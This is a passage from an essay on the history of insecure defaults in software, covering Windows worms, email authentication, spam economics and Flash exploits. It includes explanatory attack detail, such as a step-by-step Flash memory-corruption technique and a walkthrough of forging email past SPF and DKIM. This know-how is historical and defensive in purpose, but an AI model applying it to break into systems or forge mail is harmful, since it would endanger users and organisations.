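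A first version appeared on 12 July and did little because of a programming mistake. Every copy of the worm started its random number generator from the same number, so they all tried the same list of addresses. On 19 July, 23 days after the patch, somebody released a version without the mistake. It infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, and 2,000 a minute at its peak. One consultancy put the cost of Code Red and a successor at $2.6 billion, but such totals rest on guesses about lost working time and are far less reliable than the count of machines.

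The number of infected machines rose at about eight in the morning local time and fell in the evening as people went home, even though the flaw was in web server software and web servers run day and night. Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server, and they questioned the wisdom of switching software on without telling the user. Among the machines they could classify, home connections far outnumbered professional servers. Some of the densest clusters of infected machines were on Microsoft's networks.

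Every day from 24 July, the team randomly sampled ten thousand of the machines infected on 19 July and checked whether their owners had installed the free patch. Newspapers and television had covered the worm heavily and had announced that it would start again on 1 August, yet in the last week of July the patched share grew by only about 1.5% a day. It rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned. By mid-August, owners had patched about 60% of the machines in the United States and 13% of those in China.

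### Slammer, January 2003, and the arithmetic of a worm

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, infected at least 75,000 machines through a flaw in Microsoft's database program SQL Server and in MSDE 2000, a small version of it for desktop machines. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, in July 2002. The worm had no instructions to do damage, but it clogged networks with copies of itself, which caused cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

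Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Code Red's growth, like Slammer's at the start, followed the logistic curve that describes an epidemic in a population of fixed size. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *K* the rate at which each infected machine finds new victims at the very start. As the worm spreads, a growing part of its attempts land on machines that already have it, and only the share (1 − *a*) succeeds:

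da/dt = K · a · (1 − a)

The solution, with *T* as the moment when half the vulnerable machines are infected, is

a(t) = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

At the start *a* is tiny and growth is practically exponential, so the doubling time is ln 2 / K. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives K = 0.693 / 8.5, or about 0.082 a second, which is 4.9 new victims a minute for each infected machine. Starting from one machine among 75,000, the equation gives:

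| Time since release | Infected machines | Share of 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 | 0.02% |
| 1 minute | 133 | 0.2% |
| 1 minute 30 seconds | 1,510 | 2% |
| 2 minutes | 14,400 | 19% |
| 2 minutes 30 seconds | 54,900 | 73% |
| 3 minutes | 72,700 | 97% |

If the Slammer worm had kept growing at its initial rate, it would have infected very few machines after one minute and nearly all the vulnerable ones after three. It took up to ten minutes to reach 90% of them because it ran out of network capacity. Early on, an infected machine made an average of about 4,000 infection attempts a second. At that rate, 75,000 machines would have made 300 million attempts a second, but the observed peak was 55 million.

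The paper also states that each infected machine found seven new victims a minute, but under the equation that rate means doubling every six seconds, which does not fit the doubling time. An independent check supports the slower rate. Slammer picked addresses at random from the roughly 4.3 billion that exist, so K should equal the attempts per second multiplied by the share of addresses that are vulnerable. That is 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion, or 0.07 a second, close to the 0.082 above. Either rate leads to the same conclusion about human defenders. Many sites blocked the worm's port within an hour, but Moore and colleagues point out that this reduced traffic without limiting the spread, since almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

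By the formula for K, if only a tenth as many vulnerable machines accept connections from unknown computers, K falls to a tenth and the doubling time rises from 8.5 seconds to 85. A setting that blocks those connections on ordinary machines therefore slows the worm for everybody, including people who haven't patched.

### Blaster, and a firewall that came switched off

Windows XP already included a firewall when it went on sale in October 2001, but Microsoft shipped it switched off. The Internet Connection Firewall, as it was called, blocked incoming connections that the user's machine had not initiated. Three months earlier, the Code Red worm had infected hundreds of thousands of machines with services reachable from the internet, many of them in homes and small offices.

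In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo titled *Trustworthy Computing*. He wrote that when staff had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, they should choose security. Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for several weeks while thousands of developers took training and searched existing code for flaws. This changed products still in development, but not the settings of the copies of XP that people had already bought or that Microsoft continued to ship.

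The Blaster worm began to spread on 11 August 2003 through a flaw in the Windows service that lets programs call each other over a network. Microsoft had released a patch less than four weeks earlier. An unpatched machine could catch the worm merely by being online. About 80% of the worm's attempts targeted Windows XP. Outside counts at the time put the number of infected machines in the hundreds of thousands, and Microsoft later put it in the millions.

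Within days Microsoft announced that new copies of XP would come with the firewall on. Steven Lipner, its director of security strategy, defended the earlier setting. Bekker's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* quotes him calling it "probably the right decision when we shipped XP" and reports that he added that times change. His defense has some merit, because a firewall that refuses all incoming connections breaks file sharing, some games and the tools companies use to manage their machines, and a new system that broke people's programs might have sold less well. But by October 2001 Microsoft had seen what Code Red did, and it had already written the firewall. The facts that justified the new setting in 2003 were mostly available two years earlier, though two more worms had since added pressure to act on them.

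Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows security and had long criticised Microsoft, welcomed the decision. He said it was the first time Microsoft had changed the defaults of an existing product. Until then, customers had to buy the next version to get different defaults.

### Service Pack 2

Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a free update released in August 2004, brought the new default to machines that people already owned. In *Changes to Functionality in Windows XP Service Pack 2*, Microsoft's guide to the update, Andersen and Abella (2004) write that it was meant to make Windows harder to attack "even if the latest updates are not applied". They note that updates for some known worms had been available days or weeks before the attacks.

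The firewall now came on by default and closed ports except when a program was using them. Microsoft recompiled core parts of Windows so that an overlong input would be less likely to let an attacker take control. On processors that supported it, Windows blocked code from running in memory meant only for data. Microsoft also tightened the handling of email attachments and limited what scripts could do in Internet Explorer.

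Service Pack 2 also turned off the Messenger service, which let computers on a network send each other short notices. According to *Part 2* of the guide (Andersen and Abella, 2004), the service had started automatically in earlier versions and accepted connections from outside, though few people still used it. A standard copy of XP contained about 150 components that other programs, and in some cases other machines, could call on. Many had weak security settings or none, and an administrator would have had to check them one by one to know how exposed a machine was. Service Pack 2 set minimum restrictions for all of them, so that only administrators could start one from another machine.

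These changes broke some of the tools that administrators used to manage users' computers remotely. Tools for managing disks, services, event logs and user accounts failed with messages such as "The network path was not found", because they needed port 445, which the firewall now closed. An administrator could reopen the port with one command, but this gave up some of the protection. Programs that used the Messenger service to show notices also failed. At the end of August 2004, US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, urged people to install the update, but its alert, *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2*, told them to back up their data first and linked to a Microsoft list of programs known to lose some function.

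Some evidence suggests that infections fell, though nobody ran a clean comparison. In August 2005 a worm called Zotob exploited a new Windows flaw within days of the patch, mainly striking machines running the older Windows 2000. On XP with Service Pack 2, an outsider needed a valid login to use the same flaw. Microsoft's later counts from its malware removal tool also showed fewer infections on XP machines with newer service packs, but this evidence is weaker because people who install updates probably take more care in other ways. Home routers, which were spreading in the same years, also block unrequested connections, so they may account for some of the improvement. Attackers could still reach people through email and the browser, where this kind of firewall makes little difference.

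### What remained after 2004

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, got in through the service behind Windows file sharing. Microsoft had released a patch about four weeks earlier. Windows by then had its firewall on by default, but a machine that shared files had to let connections to that service through, and office networks were full of such machines. Conficker also guessed weak passwords and spread on USB sticks. Estimates ran to several million infected machines, more than Code Red and Slammer combined.

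On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry used a flaw in version 1 of SMB to encrypt people's files and demand a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. On 14 March Microsoft had released a patch for the versions of Windows it still supported. It released one for Windows XP, which it no longer supported, only after the attack had begun. In September 2016 a Microsoft engineer responsible for SMB had publicly urged customers to stop using version 1. In autumn 2017 Microsoft stopped including the server half of version 1 in new installations of Windows 10.

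Microsoft took longer still to restrict macros. In February 2022, 23 years after the Melissa virus, it announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default, with no button to enable them. The change began to reach users that spring. Microsoft withdrew it in July after complaints, then resumed it later that month.

Windows Vista, which reached consumers in 2007, stopped storing the LAN Manager password hash by default, but NTLM, a family of login methods developed from LAN Manager, remained in use. Microsoft declared NTLM deprecated in June 2024, meaning it would no longer develop it, and dropped the oldest version from that year's releases of Windows. Early in 2026 it published a staged plan that ends with NTLM off by default in the next major release of Windows Server, though administrators could still turn it back on. The reason for the delay has hardly changed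 since Mudge's 1997 complaint. Some old program or device on the network still needs the old method, and its owner will notice if the method disappears, while a stolen password may go unnoticed for years.

### Four answers for Windows

Windows had several weaknesses, and the answers differ between them:

| Weakness | Public description | First large harm | Default changed by Microsoft | Years from description to change |
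|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs inside documents | 1995, the Concept virus | 1999, Melissa | 2022 | 27 |
| Services open to the internet | January 1997, Hobbit | July 2001, Code Red | August 2004 | 7½ |
| LAN Manager password hash | 1997, L0phtCrack | No single event | 2007 | 10 |

Windows XP is a clearer example than Windows 95 of a system that spread despite known insecurity. About 40 million copies of Windows 95 had gone out before Hobbit's 1997 warning, so those buyers had no equally detailed warning to ignore. By the time Windows XP went on sale, researchers had described the danger of leaving Windows services open, and Code Red had put that danger in the news. Microsoft sold about 17 million copies in the first two months, with the firewall off.

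People knew in advance about the kind of weakness Blaster exploited, but as far as the record shows, nobody outside Microsoft had described the particular flaw until July 2003. Hobbit had warned that Windows machines were reachable and badly configured, so any such flaw would matter a great deal. XP is therefore a somewhat weaker example of known insecurity than email, where Thomas had described the exact forgery in 1974. It is a stronger example in another way, because the harm was already large and public when people bought XP.

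## 1997 to 2026: email was repaired in layers, mostly by the largest mail providers

Nobody owned email, so nobody could protect its users with a single update, the way Microsoft could turn on a firewall for millions of people. The repairs came piecemeal from mail server operators, filter writers, and eventually a few companies that held most of the world's mailboxes. Each repair was added to a system that still accepted any name in the From line.

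### How much mail was spam, and why it paid

Only scattered estimates of spam from single providers exist for the late 1990s. In its 2003 law against spam, the US Congress put unsolicited commercial mail at over half of all email, up from an estimated 7% in 2001. Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) put the share at 80 to 90% in the years before 2012 and reported the first signs of a fall in figures from the security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky's later yearly counts dropped further, to about 47% in 2024. A fall from 85% to 47% means going from nearly six spam messages for every genuine one to slightly under one. Kaspersky's counts come from its own monitoring and measure the spam that is sent, which is far more than people see.

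A message costs almost nothing to send, so a spammer can profit even if nearly everybody ignores it. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how few buyers were enough. It studied Storm, a botnet whose infected machines sent spam on orders from a handful of master servers, with some of those machines relaying the orders to others. The researchers let Storm infect eight of their own machines, which became relays, and changed the orders passing through them so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. The recipients would have received the spam anyway. The copy of the pharmacy site took no payment details, and the team counted a sale whenever a visitor reached the purchase page.

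| Pharmacy campaign, 26 days in 2008 | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages that Storm's machines had orders to send | 348 million |
| Visitors to the site, without automated crawlers | about 10,500 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |
| Value of those purchases | $2,732 |

That is one sale for every 12 million messages. The team estimated that it had seen about 1.5% of Storm, which would put the whole botnet's pharmacy sales at about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign ran. A year at the higher rate comes to about $3.5 million. Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rates to other campaigns because 28 sales is a very small sample.

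Hiring a spammer to send these messages would have lost money. The going price was a little under $80 per million messages, so sending 348 million would have cost about $28,000, ten times what the site would have taken in. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably selling the drugs themselves, using other people's machines to send the spam. The owners of those machines paid for the electricity and the connection, and recipients spent time dealing with the spam and filtering it.

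Economists call such losses external costs, because they fall on people who neither made nor bought the product. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1. The ratio would be larger if it included costs outside the United States. The income figure is less certain, because it relies on infiltrations like the one at Storm. An earlier version of the paper (Reiley and Rao) put the ratio at three times that of car theft.

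### Closed relays and blocklists

In 1997 the engineer Paul Vixie began publishing a list of internet addresses that sent spam or helped others send it. Mail servers could check the list automatically through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as college.example into numerical addresses. For example, when a machine at 192.0.2.1 connects to a mail server, the server reverses the number and looks up 1.2.0.192 under the blocklist's domain name. If DNS returns an entry, the machine is on the list, and the server can refuse its mail before reading any of it.

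Blocklists gave the owners of open relays, servers that carried mail for anybody, a reason to close them, because other sites might otherwise refuse the organisation's ordinary mail as well. In 1998, 16 years after the SMTP standard, the developers of Sendmail, then the most common mail server program, released a version that refused by default to relay for strangers. Open relays went from common to rare within a few years.

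Kanich and colleagues say that blocklists then drove spammers to create the large botnets, because each newly infected home computer had an address with a clean record. The lists had some success against botnets too. Of about 40,900 machines in the Storm botnet that reported deliveries, 81% appeared on the one list the researchers watched, and most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive their orders. Those listed later were typically added within an hour and a half. But many of the smaller domains that Storm targeted accepted mail from its machines at the same rate before and after they were listed, apparently because these domains did not use the list or anything like it.

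### Filters that learn from past mail

Blocklists reject mail based on the machine that sent it, while filters examine the message itself. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham's essay "A Plan for Spam" popularized one kind of filter. Researchers had tried the method earlier, but they had little genuine mail to work with because it is private. *Spam* (Brunton, 2013) describes how some researchers used the internal messages of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal.

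The method is called Bayesian filtering, after a rule of probability that tells how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. The filter begins with mail that a user has already sorted. Suppose it has 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 genuine ones, with these counts:

| Word | Spam messages containing it | Genuine messages containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pharmacy | 200 | 4 | 50 |
| discount | 150 | 30 | 5 |
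| meeting | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| minutes | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |

A new message arrives with the words "pharmacy" and "discount". If spam and genuine mail are equally common, the odds start at 1 to 1. The filter multiplies them by the ratio for each word:

1 × 50 × 5 = 250

The odds are 250 to 1 that the message is spam, a probability of 250/251, or 99.6%. A filter that blocks everything above 90% would block it. Multiplying like this assumes that words occur independently, but "discount" and "pharmacy" tend to appear together. The result therefore overstates the certainty, though it is usually good enough to sort mail.

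A spammer can fight back by adding innocent words. With "meeting" and "minutes" in the text, the odds that the message is spam become 250 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.5, a probability of 71%, and it gets through. Graham proposed that each person's filter learn from that person's mail, so that a spammer could not know which words would help. Kanich and colleagues describe how spammers then used botnets to generate a different text for every message and send even more of them. By 2008, spammers were sending over 120 billion messages a day, according to one estimate.

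The method does little against a careful forgery. In the earlier example, a stranger emails Ana posing as her bank manager and asks for her account number. If Ana gets real mail from her bank, her filter has learned that "account" is a normal word for her.

Large providers also have an advantage in filtering. A company that handles mail for hundreds of millions of people notices a new campaign sooner than a college with one part-time administrator, and it can spread the cost of filtering over more users. Reiley and Rao cite these economies of scale as one reason a few companies came to provide most email. Google says Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. Even if both figures are right, up to 15 million such messages could still reach inboxes every day.

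### A law, and a registry that the FTC declined to build

The CAN-SPAM Act, which Congress passed in December 2003, allowed unsolicited commercial email but banned false sender information and deceptive subject lines. It required senders to include a postal address and a way to opt out. It also overrode stricter state laws, including a California law that would have required senders to get recipients' consent in advance.

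In 2003 Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to plan a national do-not-email registry, modelled on the popular do-not-call list for telephones that had opened that year. The FTC advised against it in June 2004. It argued that a registry would be a list of millions of working addresses that spammers would try to obtain, and that nobody could enforce it while senders were untraceable. The FTC concluded that the industry first had to find a way to authenticate where a message came from, a problem Bob Thomas had raised in 1974, and it called a meeting on the subject that autumn.

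By then, criminals sending forged mail had moved from posing as AOL staff to posing as banks. The research firm Gartner estimated that phishing cost American banks and card issuers $1.2 billion in 2003, though the figure is rough because it came from a survey.

### Two letters and three checks

Engineers built three checks over the next decade. Sender Policy Framework (SPF) took shape from 2003, DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) became a standard in 2007, and a group of large companies, PayPal and Google among them, announced Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) in 2012. None of them changes SMTP. The owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, publishes records in the DNS, and a receiving server may look them up or not. Ana's bank would publish something like this:

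| Check | Record for bank.example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | `v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.1 -all` | Only the machine at 192.0.2.1 may send mail for this domain |
| DKIM | `k=rsa; p=` and a long key | Anyone can use this key to test the bank's signatures |
| DMARC | `v=DMARC1; p=reject` | Servers should refuse mail that has this domain in the From line and fails the test |

When the real manager writes to Ana, the bank's server adds a signature computed from the message text and a secret key that only the bank holds. The college's server takes the domain from the MAIL FROM line, looks up its SPF record and finds the connecting machine listed there. It then fetches the bank's public key and confirms that the signature matches the text.

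A forger who connects from 203.0.113.9 and gives bank.example as the MAIL FROM address fails SPF. But the server checks the MAIL FROM address, while Ana reads the From line, and a more skilled forger can use a different domain in each. This forger registers crook.example, publishes valid SPF and DKIM records for it, and puts it in MAIL FROM. The forger then signs the message with crook.example's key and puts the bank's address in the From line. The message passes both checks because it does come from crook.example.

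DMARC closes this gap with a rule called alignment, which requires at least one of the two checks to pass for the domain that the reader sees.

| Step | Manager's letter | Forged letter |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Passes for bank.example | Passes for crook.example |
| DKIM | Passes for bank.example | Passes for crook.example |
| Domain in the From line | bank.example | bank.example |
| Alignment | Yes | No |
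| Result if the bank's policy is `reject` | Server delivers it | Server refuses it |
| Result if the policy is `quarantine` | Server delivers it | Server marks it as suspicious, usually as spam |
| Result if the policy is `none` | Server delivers it | Server treats it like any other mail |

DMARC also answers an old objection to signatures, that a forger can leave them off. Tatang, Zettl and Holz (2021) point out in *The Evolution of DNS-based Email Authentication* that a server relying only on DKIM cannot tell whether a domain never signs its mail or someone has removed the signature. The domain's published DMARC policy removes that ambiguity.

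The `none` policy lets domain owners get reports from receiving servers on mail that fails the checks, without asking them to block it. Companies often learn from these reports that a payroll contractor or newsletter service has been sending mail in their name from unlisted machines. Blocking failed mail before fixing this would lose real messages. Strict policies can also block legitimate mail that is forwarded or sent through a mailing list. If Ana's old address forwards the bank's mail to her new one, the forwarding machine isn't on the bank's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a line at the bottom of each message breaks the signature. When Yahoo switched to `reject` in April 2014, other providers began to refuse messages that Yahoo's users had sent to mailing lists. Klensin had warned in 2008 against losses of this kind. The `none` policy was meant to be temporary, but many domains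 have never moved beyond it.

### Adoption by domain and by message

*Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) found that, among the million most popular website domains, 47% of those with mail servers published an SPF record and only 1.1% published a DMARC policy. Of the SPF records, 29% gave little protection because they authorised tens of thousands of IP addresses. Yet in April 2015 Gmail could validate 94% of the messages it received using SPF or DKIM, because a few huge providers sent most of the mail and had set up authentication properly, while hundreds of thousands of small servers had not.

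STARTTLS, an extension from 2002, lets two mail servers encrypt the connection between them. The same paper reports that the encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing mail rose from 47% to 71% within three weeks in May 2014, probably because two other large providers, Yahoo and Outlook, had switched STARTTLS on. The protection was weak against anyone who interfered with the connection, because a server that failed to set up encryption would send the message unencrypted. Network equipment was stripping the encryption from 96% of the mail sent from Tunisia to Gmail. Durumeric and colleagues could not tell how much of this was spying, and noted that some security products did it to inspect mail.

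Tatang and colleagues followed about two million domains from December 2018 to May 2020. Around half had SPF and 11% had DMARC, ten times the share five years earlier. About 70% of the DMARC records used the `none` policy and 15% used `reject`, so fewer than 2% of all domains used DMARC to request that receivers reject forged mail. About 3% used SPF, DKIM and DMARC together. That figure is a lower bound because a domain's DKIM key is stored under a label that can be found only in its messages, and the researchers had to guess from a list of some 3,500 labels. Adoption was much higher among government domains, after a binding directive required US federal agencies to adopt `reject` by October 2018. Most 2020 presidential candidates had no DMARC on their campaign domains.

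Sender records help only if the receiving server checks them. *Measuring Email Sender Validation in the Wild* (Deccio, Yadav and colleagues, 2021) tested this with emails that warned network administrators around the world about a security hole. The emails went to nearly 27,000 domains, and the study recorded which servers looked up the sender's records. Up to 85% of the domains checked SPF, and 53% checked SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The recipients ran networks with a known fault, so they were not a random sample, and a server that looks up a policy may still ignore it.

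Newer measurements show the same split between domains and messages. Fortra's *DMARC Adoption Trends Q2 2025* (2025) reports that a scan of the ten million most visited domains found millions still open to impersonation. Fortra sells email security, but its finding agrees with the earlier ones. DMARC coverage is much higher when counted by message. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) cites Cloudflare data in which 5.26% of scanned messages came from domains with no DMARC policy, down from 6.54% a year earlier. In 2015, about 74% of Gmail's incoming mail came from such domains. Cloudflare and Gmail see different mail, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is too wide for that difference to plausibly explain it.

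### The rules of 2022 to 2025

Publishing a DMARC policy mainly protects other people from mail that forges the publisher's domain, and for years the owner of an ordinary domain lost nothing by putting it off. The large mailbox providers changed that by refusing unauthenticated mail. In 2022 Gmail began to require some form of authentication for messages sent to its users, and the number of unauthenticated messages those users received fell by 75% (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*).

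From February 2024, Google required anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe with one click, act on those requests within two days and keep spam complaints below a set rate. Yahoo introduced matching rules at the same time. Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 for its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. Google later said that its users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. Nobody outside the company has checked that number, though Cloudflare's figures also suggest a decline.

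A shop with 50,000 customers on Gmail needs its mail to reach them, so it fixes its email authentication records. No law required this, and the FTC's 2004 report had left the job to industry. The change took 20 years and came once three or four companies held enough mailboxes to set terms for everyone else.

The rules require less than they seem to, because all three providers accept a DMARC policy of `none`. A bulk sender's own messages must pass the checks, but others may still be able to forge its domain. The stranger who writes only to Ana is not a bulk sender. He does now need some form of authentication to reach a Gmail address, and crook.example supplies it. Whether Gmail then stops the forged letter depends on the bank's policy and Gmail's filters.

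### Mail that passes every check

Even if the bank publishes `reject`, the stranger can register bamk.example, with an *m* in place of the *n*, and set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it. His message then passes all three checks, including alignment, because it does come from bamk.example. He may not need the lookalike domain, since many phone mail apps show only the sender's display name, and an account at any free provider can use the name "Your Bank".

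Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, registered a company in Latvia under the same name as an Asian hardware supplier of Facebook and Google. Between 2013 and 2015, he and his partners sent the two firms invoices and forged contracts from email accounts made to look like the supplier's. They collected more than $120 million, even though both firms were highly skilled technically and Google ran Gmail. Rimasauskas pleaded guilty in a New York court in 2019.

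A hijacked account is even harder to detect. The criminal obtains an accountant's password, often by phishing, and reads the mail for a few weeks. When a large invoice is due, he replies in the existing thread from the real account, saying that the bank details have changed. The message passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC because it did come from the accountant's server.

The FBI calls this kind of payment fraud business email compromise. Its Internet Crime Report for 2024 counted 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in losses, an average of about $129,000 each. In 2015, when about one domain in a hundred had a DMARC policy, reported losses were around $250 million. These figures cover only victims who complain to the FBI, mostly Americans, and part of the increase must come from better reporting. Nobody can say what the losses would have been without the checks. Still, losses grew as the checks spread,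 which one would expect if criminals had moved to methods the checks do not cover.

### Did people leave?

Spam led some people to use email less. In a 2003 survey by the Pew Internet Project, 25% of American email users said that spam had reduced their use. The share rose to 29% in 2004 and fell to 22% in 2005, while spam was still growing. The surveys left out anyone who had already given up email. The number of users kept rising, and the market research firm Radicati estimates that it grew from about two billion in 2012 to more than four billion in 2024. Many personal conversations have moved to messaging apps, but those apps were also faster and worked better on phones, so it is hard to say how much spam contributed.

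Insecurity did more to change what people trust email with. Banks tell customers that they will never ask for a password by email. Many companies require a phone call to a known number before they pay into a new account, usually because they or someone else had a loss. These limits fit the weak form of the claim about AI agents, but they are uneven. As Deccio and colleagues point out, most websites still let anyone who can read a person's mail reset that person's password. Few people seem to have given up email resets for security reasons.

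### The fourth answer for email

Large losses from forged mail, absent from email's first 25 years, began around 2003 with the phishing of bank customers. Sendmail's developers had already closed relays by default in 1998, and the big providers filtered spam without asking their users to do anything, but the default for forged senders didn't change until Google acted in 2022, 48 years after Thomas's note. Google and Yahoo made further changes together in 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025. These defaults apply only to mail arriving at a few very large companies. A newly registered domain usually has no DMARC policy, and anyone can forge mail from it until the owner adds one that blocks forgeries.

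## 1996 to 2021: Flash reached almost every browser and was then removed

Unlike email, the Flash browser plug-in always had one maker at a time, which could patch every copy. Its makers added serious protections over the years, but the browser companies eventually removed Flash, which never happened to email or Windows.

### What Flash did that browsers could not

In 1996, web browsers showed text, still pictures and short looping images. That year a small company, FutureWave, released a program for drawing animations and a player for watching them in the browser. Macromedia bought the company within months and renamed the product Flash, and Adobe bought Macromedia in 2005. Flash stored a bouncing ball as an outline and a path instead of as a separate picture for every moment, so cartoons were small enough to download over a telephone modem. Later versions added ActionScript, a programming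 language people used to build games, and from 2002 Flash could play video.

A plug-in is a separate program that the browser loads to handle content it cannot display itself. When a page contained a Flash file, the browser passed it to the Flash player, which ran it immediately. *Flash in the Dark* (Sridhar, Chirva and colleagues, 2017) explains why the player was so complex. A Flash file packs together images, sounds, text and compiled script. The player started running the file before it had fully downloaded, so it had to check instructions whose targets might not have arrived yet. It also contained decoders for nearly every major video, sound, picture and font format.

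For most of its history the player ran with the user's own permissions, so it could read, change or delete anything the user could. The files it played could come from any website, or from an advertiser whose banner appeared on a respectable newspaper's page, and they could run without the reader clicking on anything.

### How a Flash file could take over a computer

Programs keep their data in memory, which works like a long row of numbered cells. Suppose the player sets aside 100 cells for part of a font, and the file supplies 120 values. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the last 20 values overwrite whatever is stored in the next 20 cells. An accidental overwrite ordinarily crashes the program, but an attacker can arrange beforehand what is stored in those cells.

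Brand and Evans (2015), two members of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, described the method that most recent attacks on Flash had used. The attacker's script requests lists of numbers from the player until one of them probably sits just after an area of memory that a bug allows the script to overflow. The player stores each list's length beside its contents, and the overflow changes that length from, say, a thousand to four billion. When the script then requests item three million, the player accepts the request and returns some other part of its own memory, which the script can now read and change. Finally, the attacker changes an address that the player uses to find its own code, so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions instead. Other attacks changed a list's length through a different kind of bug, in which the player keeps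 using a piece of memory after releasing it.

Memory errors made up about 70% of the Flash flaws that Sridhar and colleagues classified. Between 2008 and July 2014 they counted 219 in Flash's ActionScript engine and 76 in the engines browsers use to run JavaScript. They suggest that Flash did worse because it handled more formats and only Adobe's programmers worked on its mostly secret code, whereas several companies wrote JavaScript engines and some published their code. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

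### Nearly every desktop, and a rising count of flaws

*Flash Player installed on 97% of Internet-enabled desktops*, a 2003 forum post, quoted Macromedia's claim that 97.4% of web users could view Flash without installing anything. By November 2006, Adobe was advertising that Flash reached more than 700 million desktops and mobile devices. Its page *Flash Player penetration* claimed that Flash was installed on 99.0% of connected desktops in eight rich countries in 2009, compared with 80% for Java, another plug-in, and 65% for Apple's QuickTime video player.

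That difference mattered to YouTube, which opened in 2005 and played its videos through Flash. A site that relied on QuickTime would have had to turn away about one visitor in three or ask them to install it first. According to eWeek's *Adobe AIR, Flash Installations Surge*, Adobe claimed that people watched more than 80% of online video with Flash.

People doubted the 99% figure at the time. Alphr's *99% Flash Player Penetration* (2009) pointed out that the total number of PCs came from a two-year-old forecast, and that the 99% included every player that could show content made for version 7. Only about 55% of PCs had the current version, 10. A Slashdot post, *Is Flash Really On 99% of Net Devices?*, made a weaker objection, that the survey had asked only 4,600 people, or 0.0005% of the 956 million devices. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points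 however large the population is.

The table sets these claims beside the flaws that Sridhar and colleagues counted in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

| Year | Use of Flash | Flaws reported that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 97.4% of web users | Not in the count |
| 2006 | Over 700 million devices | Not in the count |
| 2008 | No comparable figure | 18 |
| 2009 | 99.0% of connected desktops in eight countries | 21 |
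| 2010 | 75% of web video, according to Adobe | 59 |
| 2011 to 2013 | No comparable figure | 63, 66 and 56 |
| 2014 | 80% of Chrome's desktop users on a given day | 64 |
| 2015 | No comparable figure | 328 |

More people were looking for Flash flaws in 2015, so that year's fivefold jump does not mean that Flash became five times worse. At a 2016 conference, Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero said she had reported a third of Flash's vulnerabilities. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) found that criminals never used many of the flaws in the main public database. *Adobe Flash Player Vulnerabilities* lists 1,084 Flash flaws since 2006, of which 36 (3%) are in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. The government began the catalogue only in 2021 and has surely missed some older attacks.

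### Exploit kits

An exploit is input or code that uses a software flaw. An exploit kit is a website that holds a collection of exploits and tries to infect its visitors, who usually arrive through a hacked page or a malicious advertisement and notice nothing. The kit identifies the visitor's browser and plug-ins, picks the exploit most likely to work, and installs a program chosen by the criminal paying for the service. Recorded Future's *Gone in a Flash* describes customers who paid for each successful installation. The best-known kit, Angler, appeared in 2013. In October 2015, the network company Cisco disrupted up to half of Angler's activity. The disrupted part was reportedly targeting 90,000 people a day and earning over $30 million a year.

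Security companies regularly ranked the ten flaws that exploit kits used most. According to NTT Group figures in The Register (2016), eight of the ten were in Java and one was in Flash in 2013, but all ten were in Flash in 2015. Recorded Future's top ten for the first nine months of 2015 included eight Flash flaws. It ranked flaws by how often web pages mentioned them together with a kit, which measures attention rather than infections, but both companies found that most of the top ten were in Flash that year. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), a study of a criminal market, also found Adobe's and Oracle's products prominent in kits (Oracle makes Java). It explains that these products are designed to accept whatever a website sends.

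Other attackers used Flash against chosen targets. In March 2011 four employees of EMC, the parent company of the security firm RSA, received emails that seemed to come from a recruitment website. The attached spreadsheet, named "2011 Recruitment plan", contained a Flash file that exploited a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before the maker has a patch. The attackers then stole data about SecurID, the login tokens that RSA sold to defence contractors and others, and RSA had to replace customers' tokens around the world. EMC put the cost at $66 million in a single quarter. The attack exploited a weakness in email as well as one in Flash, because the sender's address was forged.

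### Updates, sandboxes and a click

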